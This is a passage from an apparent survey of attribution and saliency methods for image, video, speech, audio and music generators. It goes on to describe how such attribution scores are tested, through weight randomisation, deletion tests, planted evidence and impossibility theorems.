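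Much of the later work aims at better outlines. *RefAM* (2025) scored slightly higher than ConceptAttention on the first two tests (71.4% and 78.6%). *Seg4Diff* (2025) looks for the layers most important for matching text to image regions, and *MMDiff* (2026) reuses the separate stream of concepts to extract maps for general words such as "object" and "background". According to *MAVISEG* (2026), such methods usually read the maps at a single denoising step. One step may be enough to find an object, but it can't show when the object formed.

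ConceptAttention's maps also depend on which other concepts the user lists. If a patch has raw scores of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sofa", the softmax gives "cat" 0.73. Adding "kitten", also with a raw score of 2, lowers this to 0.42, although the image is the same. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, reduce this dependence with Shapley values. They compute a concept's map with every possible subset of the other concepts and average the changes.

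With several concepts listed, this method raised the IoU from 0.476 to 0.553 on Pascal VOC and from 0.350 to 0.390 on the harder MS COCO collection. It needs only one run of the image model, because the software can recompute the maps from stored vectors. These Shapley values divide credit within a map, so they don't measure how the picture would change if a word were removed from the prompt.

### When the input is another image

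Some models take a reference image instead of a text prompt. In virtual try-on, for example, the model receives a photo of a shirt and generates an image of a person wearing it. *I²AM* (Park and Jang, 2024) produces one map showing which parts of the generated image draw on the shirt photo, and another showing which parts of the photo the model used. A more detailed version shows where in the photo a single patch of the output, such as the logo, came from.

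The map of the generated image needs an extra calculation. When the model runs, each output location spreads a total weight of 1 over the patches of the photo, so adding up the weights gives the same total at every location and the map would be blank. I²AM instead spreads a total weight of 1 from each patch of the photo over the output locations. This produces a readable map, but the model never uses these weights.

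Park and Jang score each map as the average attention inside the clothing area minus three times the average attention outside it. The score for the generated image ranked four try-on models in the same order as one standard measure of image quality, but in a different order from three others. In another test, I²AM located objects with an IoU of 0.242, not much better than randomly placed boxes (0.203).

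Park and Jang also used the maps to improve a model that confused colours. The maps showed scattered attention in one layer, so Park and Jang trained the model to concentrate that attention. The colours and all four quality measures then improved. This is better evidence than the scores that the maps are useful, although the extra training may have helped for other reasons.

### What the seed decides

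All these maps show where an object is, but the prompt often doesn't say where to put it. The position depends partly on the starting noise, which the software generates from a number called the seed. *Golden RPG* (2026) says researchers thought this noise carried no information until several studies found that some seeds work better than others for a given prompt.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) examined more than 46 million generated images. Seeds consistently affected the size, position and depth of the main subject across different prompts. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale images, and others put a band of white sky at the top.

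*All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 512 images from eight seeds, with prompts that asked for scenes such as four objects of one kind in a given setting. Averaging the cross-attention maps for the object word showed that each seed favoured different areas of the image. Seed 50 gave a correct image 14 times out of 16, and seed 23 only 3 times. A user who got a bad image from seed 23 might blame the wording of the prompt when another seed would have worked.

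If the hat appears in the top left corner, the map for "hat" will highlight that area, even though the word may not have influenced the hat's position. Generating images from the same prompt with 20 other seeds would help to separate the influence of the prompt from that of the noise. Anything that stays the same across seeds comes from the prompt or the model's general tendencies, and anything that varies depends on the noise.

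### Changing a word and keeping the seed

Removing a word and generating the image again tests the word's influence directly. Using the same seed starts both images from identical noise, but some samplers also add fresh noise at every step, which the software has to repeat too. Tang and colleagues rejected this test because even small changes to the prompt gave very different images in their pilot experiments. Those differences rule out comparing the images pixel by pixel, but the analyst can choose a target score that tolerates them, such as an object detector's confidence that the image contains a hat.

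Replacing "hat" with "crown" in a prompt measures only the effect of using one word instead of the other, which is narrower than the effect of deleting "hat", as in the Palm Coast and Seattle example. A comparison with a fixed seed explains only one image, so finding a word's usual effect requires repeating the comparison with many seeds, as in resampling.

Shapley values help when two words in a prompt have similar effects, such as "winter" and "snow" in "a village in winter under snow". Deleting one word may change the image little because the other still makes it white. Exact Shapley values for a ten-word prompt would require generating 1,024 images, each with its own series of denoising steps.

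Gradients are another option. Tang and colleagues considered them impractical because a map for every pixel would need a separate backward pass per pixel through all the denoising steps. A single target score, such as the detector's confidence, needs only one such pass, though it still takes a lot of memory or recomputation.

To find out when content becomes fixed, the analyst can change the prompt partway through generation. In an invented example, a model runs for 30 steps, starting with the prompt "a cat on a wall" and later switching to "a dog on a wall". If switching after step 5 gives a dog but switching after step 15 gives a cat, the choice of animal became fixed somewhere between those steps for that seed. The same experiment with "grey cat" and "black cat" might show that the colour becomes fixed later. Adding noise at one step and letting the process finish instead tests whether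 the model can recover from damage at that point.

### Image models that work token by token

Some image models generate an image as a series of tokens, each a code for a small part of the picture. Google's Parti, which Chakraborty and colleagues mention, is an autoregressive transformer of this kind. These models compute a probability for each token, so the attribution methods for text also work on them. For example, an analyst can delete "hat" from the prompt and recompute the probabilities of the tokens that make up the hat, without generating a new image or fixing the random seed.

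The problems with text attribution also carry over to images. Once the model has drawn the top of the hat, it can easily predict the tokens for the brim from what is already there, so the word "hat" may get little credit for them. Reading that low score as the word's total influence would repeat the self-attribution fallacy. The log-probability also depends on the exact appearance of each patch, just as it depends on exact wording in text, so it would fall if a changed prompt made the model more likely to draw a slightly different hat.

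### Video

In a video model, each map is itself a short video. Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, built a tool for Wan 2.1, an open video model based on a diffusion transformer. The version they used has 30 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each, so every word has 360 maps at each denoising step. The tool can display them separately or averaged. The maps are coarse because the model works on a compressed version of the video, in which one value covers about eight by eight pixels and four frames.

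Cole and Grierson tried four prompts with two seeds each. The map for "car" followed the car as it moved, although its brightness pulsed for reasons they couldn't identify. When the cat was playing with the ball, the maps for "cat" and "ball" each covered both. The map for "kiss" was concentrated around the faces, while the map for "romantic" spread over the whole scene.

At step 2 of 15, the video still looked like noise, but the map already showed the rough composition. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model settles the layout very early. Similarly, in *Search2Motion* (2026), early attention maps hint at how objects will move, so the software can discard unpromising seeds before generating the full video. Neither finding shows how firmly the layout is fixed at that point. Testing this would require changing the prompt after step 2.

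Cole and Grierson list several limits of their study. Some maps were noisy or unintelligible, especially for abstract words, and in longer prompts the maps for several words often covered the same region. The maps don't account for composition or for how events unfold over time, and extracting them takes a lot of memory and storage. The observations come from one model and a few prompts.

### Explaining a detector instead

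Some saliency maps of generated images explain a model other than the generator. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to tell real images from those made by one generator. They then use Integrated Gradients to find the pixels that led to the classifier's decision. A score combining the classifier's accuracy with these maps correlated negatively with how often people mistook generated images for real ones, with coefficients of −0.69 to −0.96 on four datasets.

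The classifiers often missed nearly all the images from other generators, so each had learned the flaws of one generator rather than what fake images have in common. That suits Ristori and colleagues, who want to judge a generator's quality. But a bright patch on a hand means the classifier used the hand to recognise the image as fake. It doesn't show which prompt word or denoising step made the hand look wrong.

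### Signs of a misleading map

Two words can have overlapping maps without being linked in the model. In the images that Tang and colleagues generated from captions, the maps for unrelated pairs of words had an average IoU of 47.5%. An overlap of that size between a profession and a gender, or between "cat" and "ball", can't be interpreted without comparing it to the overlap between unrelated words from the same prompt.

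A diffuse map is also hard to interpret. "Romantic" may affect the lighting of the whole scene, or it may have no particular effect and receive a little attention everywhere, as punctuation does. Display software can make these cases harder to tell apart by rescaling each map so that its highest value looks bright. Tang and colleagues show a map for a comma that looks substantial although its weights are small. Showing the maps for all the words on one scale corrects this, and regenerating the image from the same seed without the word shows whether the word had any effect.

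Even a sharp cross-attention map in the right place doesn't show what its word contributed to the image. Tang and colleagues started with the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and then "wooden", reusing the original maps each time to keep the layout the same. The shovel changed, but so did the shed, which turned grey and then wooden. All three images had the same maps, so the maps can't explain the differences.

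## Explaining speech and audio generators

Speech recognition and speech translation systems are generators too, because they produce text token by token from a recording. Most of them receive the recording as a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. A common format has 80 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, which makes 8,000 cells per second. The grid isn't divided into words or sentences as a written prompt is, so the analyst has to choose which units to remove. A single cell is too small to matter much, and removing a block of time removes every frequency at once, so the analyst can't tell which ones the model used.

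### Masking patches of sound

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, adapt a technique for dividing photographs into regions. Their method explains each output token in five steps:

1. Group neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches. SPES does this at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. In long recordings the number of patches stops growing, so they get larger.
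2. Mask about half the patches at random by setting their cells to the recording's average energy, and repeat this 20,000 times.
3. For each masked version, keep the generated prefix fixed and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and new probabilities for the next token.
4. Score each cell by its average divergence over the runs that masked it.
5. Restore the sound and score the generated prefix in the same way, replacing random earlier tokens with zero vectors in 2,000 runs.

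The average in the fourth step is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,(1-m_i)}{\sum_i (1-m_i)}$$

where $r_i$ is the divergence in run i, and $m_i$ is 0 if that run masked the cell and 1 if it didn't. If two of four runs masked a cell, with divergences of 0.8 and 0.6, the cell scores 0.7. The models had seen similar masking in training, so the changed recordings were less unfamiliar to them than a sentence with a missing word would be to a language model.

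SPES adjusts its scores for the sound and the earlier text to the same average and spread, then puts them on a common scale from 0 to 1. Fucci and colleagues interpret the resulting scores as showing the relative importance of the two inputs, but the first adjustment discards most of the information about which had the larger effect.

SPES was tested on English recordings, with one model for transcription and two for translation, into German and Spanish. The deletion test masked the highest-scored cells in steps of 5% and had the model generate the text again. A larger area under the curve indicates a better explanation for transcription, where the test measured error rate, while a smaller area is better for translation, where it measured quality.

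| Method | Transcription (higher is better) | German (lower is better) | Spanish (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking single cells | 71.4 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Adding noise outside random "bubbles" | 65.0 | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| SPES | 92.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| SPES with a fixed grid | 90.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| SPES with the token's probability as target | 87.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

SPES beat the bubble method even when limited to the same 1,000 runs. Fucci and colleagues call it crucial that the patches follow the shapes of sounds, but the fixed grid did nearly as well on deletion. Most of the gain over masking single cells therefore probably comes from masking cells in groups.

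The maps also make phonetic sense. Those for "so" and "no" both had peaks near 500 and 1,200 hertz, which fit the vowel the words share. "So" also scored high above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of an "s" lies, and "no" had a peak near 300 hertz, typical of an "n". The sound scores for punctuation and the word "years" were scattered. A question mark often depended on an earlier "what", and the model often seemed to predict "years" from a number it had just written. These findings make the maps more plausible, but the evidence for their faithfulness comes from the deletion test.

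SPES takes a lot of computation. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, needed about 27 hours to produce maps for roughly three hours of speech with their smallest model, which had transcribed it in 2.5 minutes. They tested whether the model's cross-attention, which takes almost no extra computation to record, could replace the maps. On the larger models, its correlation with SPES scores over time was 0.49 to 0.63. Papi and colleagues say this covers about half of the input's relevance, although a correlation doesn't measure what share is covered. In a deletion test, attention scored 41.2 and the full SPES maps scored 91.3. SPES maps reduced to time alone scored only 52.9, so much of the gap arises because attention has no frequency dimension.

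### Why one word form and not another

The English sentence "I am curious" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation usually needs "curioso" (masculine) or "curiosa" (feminine). An ordinary SPES map for "curiosa" mostly shows what made the model write some form of "curious". In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) extend SPES to explain why the model chose one form over the other. Yin and Neubig explained similar choices in text generation.

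Their method first computes the probability of each whole word, since a model may write a word as several tokens and the same tokens may also begin a longer word. It then computes R, the written word's share of the two forms' combined probability, and scores each masking by how far it lowers R:

$$S = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}, \qquad R = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the word the model wrote, and $p_f$ is the probability of the foil. An invented example shows why they rejected the simpler difference in probabilities. Suppose the probability of "curiosa" starts at 0.60 and that of "curioso" at 0.01.

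| Masked sound | New probabilities | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "curious" | 0.06 and 0.001 | 0.53 | 0 |
| A cue to the speaker's gender | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Because it uses raw probabilities, the difference score treats the two maskings as almost equally important, although only the second changes the balance between the forms. A difference in log-probabilities would also give the first masking a score of zero.

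Conti and colleagues tested both scores on sentences in which English speakers refer to themselves, translated into French, Italian and Spanish. They deleted the highest-scored cells and measured coverage, the share of cases in which the model still writes one of the two forms, and the flip rate, which is how often it switches gender in those cases. In French, deleting the top 2% of cells by the difference score reduced coverage to below 20%. With the relative score, coverage was still above 30% after they deleted the top 20%.

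With the relative score, deleting 5% of the cells changed more than 70% of the remaining feminine forms to masculine. For masculine forms, the flip rate levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model uses the masculine by default, in which case there may be no cue to delete. That possibility also weakens the evidence from the feminine flips, since other damage to the recording could return the model to its default. Deleting the same number of random cells would show how often that happens.

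### What in the voice decides the gender

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, looked for the cues themselves, using two kinds of translation model trained on the same public dataset. The more accurate kind, a Transformer, chose the right form for 77% to 81% of feminine terms and 91% to 94% of masculine ones. When the group replaced the information from the recording with zeros, this model's average preference for the masculine was 0.74 to 0.81, so the recording often had to override a strong bias.

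The maps scored highest between 350 and 2,500 hertz, the range of the formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and differ on average between men and women. Scores were lower between 80 and 350 hertz, the range of pitch, which earlier work had assumed such models rely on. But 99.9% of the deletions that flipped the gender included at least one cell in the pitch range, so the model may still use pitch. Even so, the scores suggest that changing only a recording's pitch wouldn't be enough to hide the speaker's gender from the model.

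The word that most often had the highest score was "I", which came first in 36% to 46% of the examples that flipped, compared with 25% to 33% of all examples. Conti and colleagues conclude that the Transformer uses "I" to connect the gendered word to the speaker's voice. However, "I" is also a vowel sound with clear formants and is common in sentences about the speaker. Masking other vowels of similar length would help separate these explanations. In the less accurate models, "I" and related words such as "my" came first in only 15% to 20% of flipped examples.

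The study covers 309 to 453 terms per language and only binary gender labels. Conti and colleagues don't recommend that systems infer gender from voices, which could harm speakers whose voices don't match expectations.

### How repeatable the maps are

A study of speech classifiers gives reason for caution about detailed attribution maps. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine copies of a speech model that differed only in their random seeds. The models identified speakers, speakers' gender, and the intent of spoken commands with at least 99% accuracy. For each recording, the study measured how much two copies overlapped in the 20% of the input with the highest attribution scores. Random scores would overlap by about 20%.

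Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent method, but at fine resolution its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. LIME was barely better than chance. Averaging fine-grained scores over whole words didn't help. Masking whole words from the start helped, but only for spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. No method was consistently reliable on gender or speaker identification.

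Overlap can be low even when a method is right, because cues to a voice are spread over the whole recording and two copies of a model may have learned different ones. Shen and colleagues also didn't test SPES, whose 20,000 runs should average out much of the noise. Still, SPES uses patches far smaller than words, and the translation studies are about this kind of cue. A claim that a model relies on a certain frequency band would be stronger if it held for a second copy trained with another seed.

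### Models that produce sound

Little attribution research covers models that generate speech, music or sound effects. Most of it relies on attention maps, and few studies change the input and measure the resulting sound.

One difficulty is the length of the output. The system described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) represents sound with 40 tokens per second, or 2,400 per minute. By comparison, *TASLA* (2025) reports that the transcripts of a standard speech collection average about 2.6 text tokens per second. Many systems also represent each short slice of sound with several codes, each from a separate list called a codebook. The first code gives a rough version of the slice, and each later code corrects the remaining error. The survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) lists EnCodec, a widely used program for converting sound to codes, at 75 or 150 slices per second. With four codebooks and 75 slices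 per second, a minute of sound takes 18,000 codes, so scoring the effect of each word in a ten-word prompt on each code would need 180,000 scores.

Scores for single codes would also be hard to interpret. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) note in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* that the codes may have no clear meaning because their training mainly rewards accurate reconstruction.

The most developed method is for AudioGen, which generates sounds from a caption. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AudioGenX*, avoid scoring separate codes by explaining the vector e that the model computes for each time step. A small network gives each caption word a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales the attention the model pays to that word. Training minimises

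$$L = -\cos(e,\ e_{\text{keep}}) + \cos(e,\ e_{\text{drop}}) + \text{penalty}$$

Here cos measures how similar two vectors are, $e_{\text{keep}}$ is the vector when the mask keeps the important words, and $e_{\text{drop}}$ is the vector when it suppresses them. The penalty discourages large mask values. Averaging the masks over time gives an explanation for the whole clip or any part of it.

For 1,000 captions, Kang and colleagues generated new clips with the masks applied and compared them with the originals using a separate sound classifier. Keeping the important words changed the probability of the original's top label by 0.132, hardly more than the 0.128 change from regenerating with the full caption. Suppressing them changed it by 0.405, compared with 0.235 for the best older method. Explaining a five-second clip took about a minute.

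In one example, a caption described rain "without thunder", but the generated clip contained thunder. "Thunder" scored high and "without" low, which suggests that the model failed to apply the negation. However, the masks act only after another network has encoded the caption, so the vector for "thunder" may already contain information from "without". Deleting "without" from the caption and generating several new clips would be a more direct test.

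### Tone of voice

Some text-to-speech models take a transcript and a caption such as "a calm, deep voice". In *How Do Instructions Shape Speech?*, Mathur, Sayed and colleagues (2026) adapted DAAM to one of these models, CapSpeech, and describe their study as the first of its kind for speech. They analysed 3,520 generated recordings, averaging attention over 25 layers and 24 generation steps to get one curve over time for each caption word.

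The attention curves for style words such as "calm" varied less over time than those for function words such as "a", with about one-ninth the variance. Mathur and colleagues conclude that style words affect the whole utterance evenly. But function words also received about three times as much attention in the layers where each group peaked, and tripling a curve multiplies its variance by nine. Relative to their average level, the curves for style words had sharper peaks.

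Mathur and colleagues also found that attention to "loud" rose and fell with the loudness of the speech, with a correlation of 0.64. Attention to "nasal" had a correlation of 0.67 with loudness, so the result for "loud" doesn't show that the model uses that word to control volume. They leave experiments that change the attention to future work. A simpler test is to replace "loud" with "quiet", keep the transcript, generate with several seeds and measure the volume.

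In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) changed a speech model's internal features rather than its input. Strengthening one feature raised the measured probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. This shows that the feature can produce laughter, but not which words in a prompt would activate it.

### Instruments, rhythm and harmony

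In music, "attribution" often means finding the training songs that influenced an output, as in *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026). Work that traces outputs to the prompt is rarer. *AIBA* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared cross-attention maps from the music generator AudioLDM 2 with the frequencies that instruments normally occupy. About 98% of the area the maps marked was in the expected bands, and the maps covered about 75% of those bands. This comparison tests whether the maps are plausible, and it doesn't cover rhythm. On another model, Stable Audio Open, the method found no separate cross-attention to record and gave flat, uninformative maps.

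Maps for prompt words may miss rhythm altogether. In *Melodia*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict instrument, style or mood from AudioLDM 2's attention maps. Average accuracy was about 80% to 90% with cross-attention maps, which link the sound to the prompt, and 20% to 33% with self-attention maps, which link parts of the sound to one another. Copying self-attention maps from an existing piece into a new one preserved the original melody and rhythm, but copying cross-attention maps did not. A rhythm consists of relations between moments, so a curve showing when the model attended to "waltz" can't describe it.

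Changing an input and measuring one musical property avoids this problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, did this with their own generator, MixAudio, which adds an instrumental part to existing music. A short recording guides the part's timbre (the characteristic sound of an instrument), and the existing music guides its harmony. Replacing the short recording raised the output's similarity in timbre to the new recording from 0.63 to 0.89 and left its harmony about the same. Replacing the existing music raised the output's harmonic correlation with the new music from 0.00 to 0.21, about the level of a real matching part, and hardly changed its timbre.

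In the second result, some of the change in harmony may come from the key label rather than the recording, because Kim and colleagues replaced the music together with separate inputs for its key and beat. Swapping only the recording, between two pieces in the same key and tempo, would isolate the recording's effect.

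## Testing whether the scores are right

Nobody can check attribution scores against the model's real reasoning, because the scores are supposed to reveal that reasoning. Zhou and Shah (2022) make this point about all such evaluations in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. Researchers therefore test the scores indirectly. Randomising the model's weights shows whether a method depends on the model at all. Deletion and insertion tests show whether the highest-scored parts affect the target score. Planted evidence shows whether a method finds a cause the researcher already knows, and prediction tests show whether the scores help people anticipate what the model will do.

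### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back until the whole network was random. At each stage they recomputed the attribution map for the same image and compared it with the original map. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the model learned. They also trained a second model on shuffled labels, which it could memorise but not generalise from, and compared the two models' maps.

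Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave the same maps even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without any training.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. With gradient times input, for example, a pixel with a value of 0 scores 0 whatever the weights are. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero, which someone who only looked at the maps could have missed.

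Later work shows that the result also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which similarity stayed deceptively high because some structure from the input survived the randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image model's built-in map after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means the same direction, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in the two maps was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Any two fairly even maps with no negative scores have a high cosine similarity. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three parts in opposite orders.

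A method can also pass on one model and fail on another. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels. But in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the classifier layer was randomized, and 0.81 after the next block was randomized too. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomized.

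For a language model, the analyst can keep the answer fixed and explain the same token in both the trained and randomised versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that generated new random scores for each set of weights would pass them.

### Deleting and restoring the right parts

Zhou and Shah turn a deletion test into a single number called comprehensiveness. For an input x with L parts, it is

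$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x^{(l)})\right]$$

where f is the target score and $x^{(l)}$ is the input without its l highest-scored parts. In the museum example, the good ranking lowers the answer's log-probability by 0, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.6, for an average of 3.85. The bad ranking gives 0, 0.1, 0 and 5.6, an average of about 1.43. The matching number for insertion, sufficiency, measures the gap that remains when only the l highest-scored parts are present, so a small value is better.

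The test has to match what the scores are meant to explain. Nguyen's rule is to change only the eligible features, leave the fixed parts alone, and rescore the same target. If an analyst scored the English prompt for its influence on "noir", the test should remove "black" and leave "Le chien est" in place. Removing the French words would also lower the probability of "noir", but that wouldn't test the scores, because the French words never received any.

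Nguyen's results for OLMoE came from a test of this kind. For each target token, Nguyen changed 12 positions in order of their scores and compared the resulting curve with those for five random orders. Integrated Gradients beat the random orders on 91% of tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, despite its large residuals. Beating random orders is a weak requirement, though, and under insertion the method failed to meet it on about a fifth of the tokens.

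### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removing words can lower the target score simply because the text no longer makes sense. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examined this problem in tests that remove parts of the input to an already trained model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how common it is, counting a changed text as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts.

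Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used Gemma-2b, a small language model, and sentences from film reviews. For the version trained to follow instructions, replacing the highest-scored words with a placeholder made 93% to 100% of the texts abnormal. Deleting the words made 20% to 81% abnormal, depending on which attribution method had chosen them. For a version fine-tuned to classify the reviews, the figure never exceeded 2.3%. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to odd wording.

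Their alternative uses a second language model, the editor, to write fluent replacements:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the label the model considers second most likely, such as "negative" for a positive review.
3. Check whether the model changes its answer. If it doesn't, mask another 10% and repeat, up to 50%.

At most 11% of the new texts made with the editors were abnormal for the instruction-following model. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked with one of the three editors. A better attribution method should need fewer changes. AG-News is a collection of news stories sorted into four topics.

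| Method | Reviews, fine-tuned | Reviews, instruction-following | AG-News, fine-tuned | AG-News, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 33.5 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| Removing one token | 35.5 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

On the news stories, no method consistently beat random scores for the instruction-following model. Integrated Gradients also did no better than random on the reviews, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it with only five steps, which may have been too few.

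The three editors produced similar rankings of the methods, whereas cruder replacements produced widely varying rankings for the instruction-following model. This makes the fluent test more trustworthy. However, an editor may change the answer by using a shortcut the model relies on, such as adding one strongly negative word, so the result depends partly on the editor's skill. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, where the editor has a clear label to aim for. With a generated answer, the editor would need a specific alternative, such as a different opening year for the museum.

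### Methods that do well by construction

Leave-one-out gets a perfect result on any test that measures how well scores correlate with the effects of removing each part separately, because its scores are those effects. Zhou and Shah prove this, and also show that leave-one-out is the best possible method for a test of whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. Neither result is evidence that leave-one-out describes the model well. When two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out gives both low scores because removing either one leaves the other in place, yet it still gets a perfect result on the correlation test.

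Huang and Chan expected Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time, to have a similar advantage in ordinary deletion tests. To reduce this advantage, they measured how often the model's decision changed instead of how far its probability fell. Value Zeroing still had the best average deletion score on Llama and the second best on Mistral.

Zhou and Shah search for the ranking that does best on the test. Their program builds a ranking one word at a time, keeping the 100 most promising candidates at each stage. On a sentiment classifier, the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency was 0.720 for this search, 0.649 for LIME, 0.481 for Integrated Gradients and 0.006 for random scores. They argue that anyone who accepts the test as a measure of quality should use the search. They also found that it did well on several other tests, including some with known answers, so its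 rankings weren't good only on the measure it optimized.

A high score can still be misleading because it also depends on the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that manipulates a model's confidence to raise its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations. Deletion scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods on one model than for claiming that one model is easier to explain than another.

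### Controlling how much information remains

Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how much of the model's original prediction remains. It favours methods with high average scores because higher scores keep more words. Huang and Chan measured this bias on film reviews with Llama, then corrected it and repeated the comparison with Llama and Mistral.

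| Method | Words kept, on average | Original Soft-NS | Ranks after correction on Llama and Mistral, of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 3rd and 5th |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 9th and 9th |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 4th and 7th |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 1st and 2nd |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 2nd and 1st |

Before the correction, random scores came second and Value Zeroing came last. The correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

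$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word i and m is the number of words. Suppose one method scores two words 0.8 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.64 and 0.04. For a target of 0.5, the test squares the first pair to get 0.64 and 0.36, and takes the square roots of the second pair to get 0.8 and 0.2. Both methods now keep one of the two words on average, and neither ranking has changed. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

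The correction is less conclusive for Soft-NC, the companion measure that removes high-scored words. Averaged over five datasets, random scores still matched or beat several real methods on both models. On the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, they beat three of the seven methods. In the published curves for one dataset, most methods did better than random only when the target was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

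Even the corrected test blanks out word vectors, so its inputs remain unnatural. Huang and Chan suggest that future work combine fluent replacements, which address this problem, with controlling the average, which addresses unequal removal.

### Planting the evidence

A researcher can also create a case where the cause is known by adding text that should determine part of the output and confirming that the output changes when the text is removed. The researcher then checks how highly the method ranks that text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite this way, using hidden instructions.

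It is important to confirm that a planted instruction changed the output, because one that changes nothing, as in the Tupper Lake example, should get a low score. A planted fact should also be one the model can't know from training, such as the opening year of an invented museum. The photosynthesis question in HETA's benchmark doesn't meet this condition.

Planted evidence is a clearer test than deletion because the researcher knows what the method should find. However, a single decisive sentence is easy to find, and a method that finds it may still miss an influence that is spread over twenty sentences or that acts through text the model wrote earlier.

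### Why a complete set of scores can mislead

Users often want to know what would happen if they changed a feature slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the best-known methods can't reliably answer this. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.
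- The feature can take a continuous range of values, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small range the user cares about.
- The model could be any member of a flexible class, one that allows any behaviour inside that range combined with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks qualify.

Under these conditions, no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Let a be the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when the output rises, and b its guaranteed chance when the output falls. Then

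$$a + b \leq 1$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0.

A model with a single feature shows why. The baseline is 0 and the real input is 1, so completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). All three models below have f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so the score is 1 in each.

| Model | Score | Slope at the input | If the feature rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
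| f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | The output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling | 1 | −2 | The output falls |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | Nothing changes |

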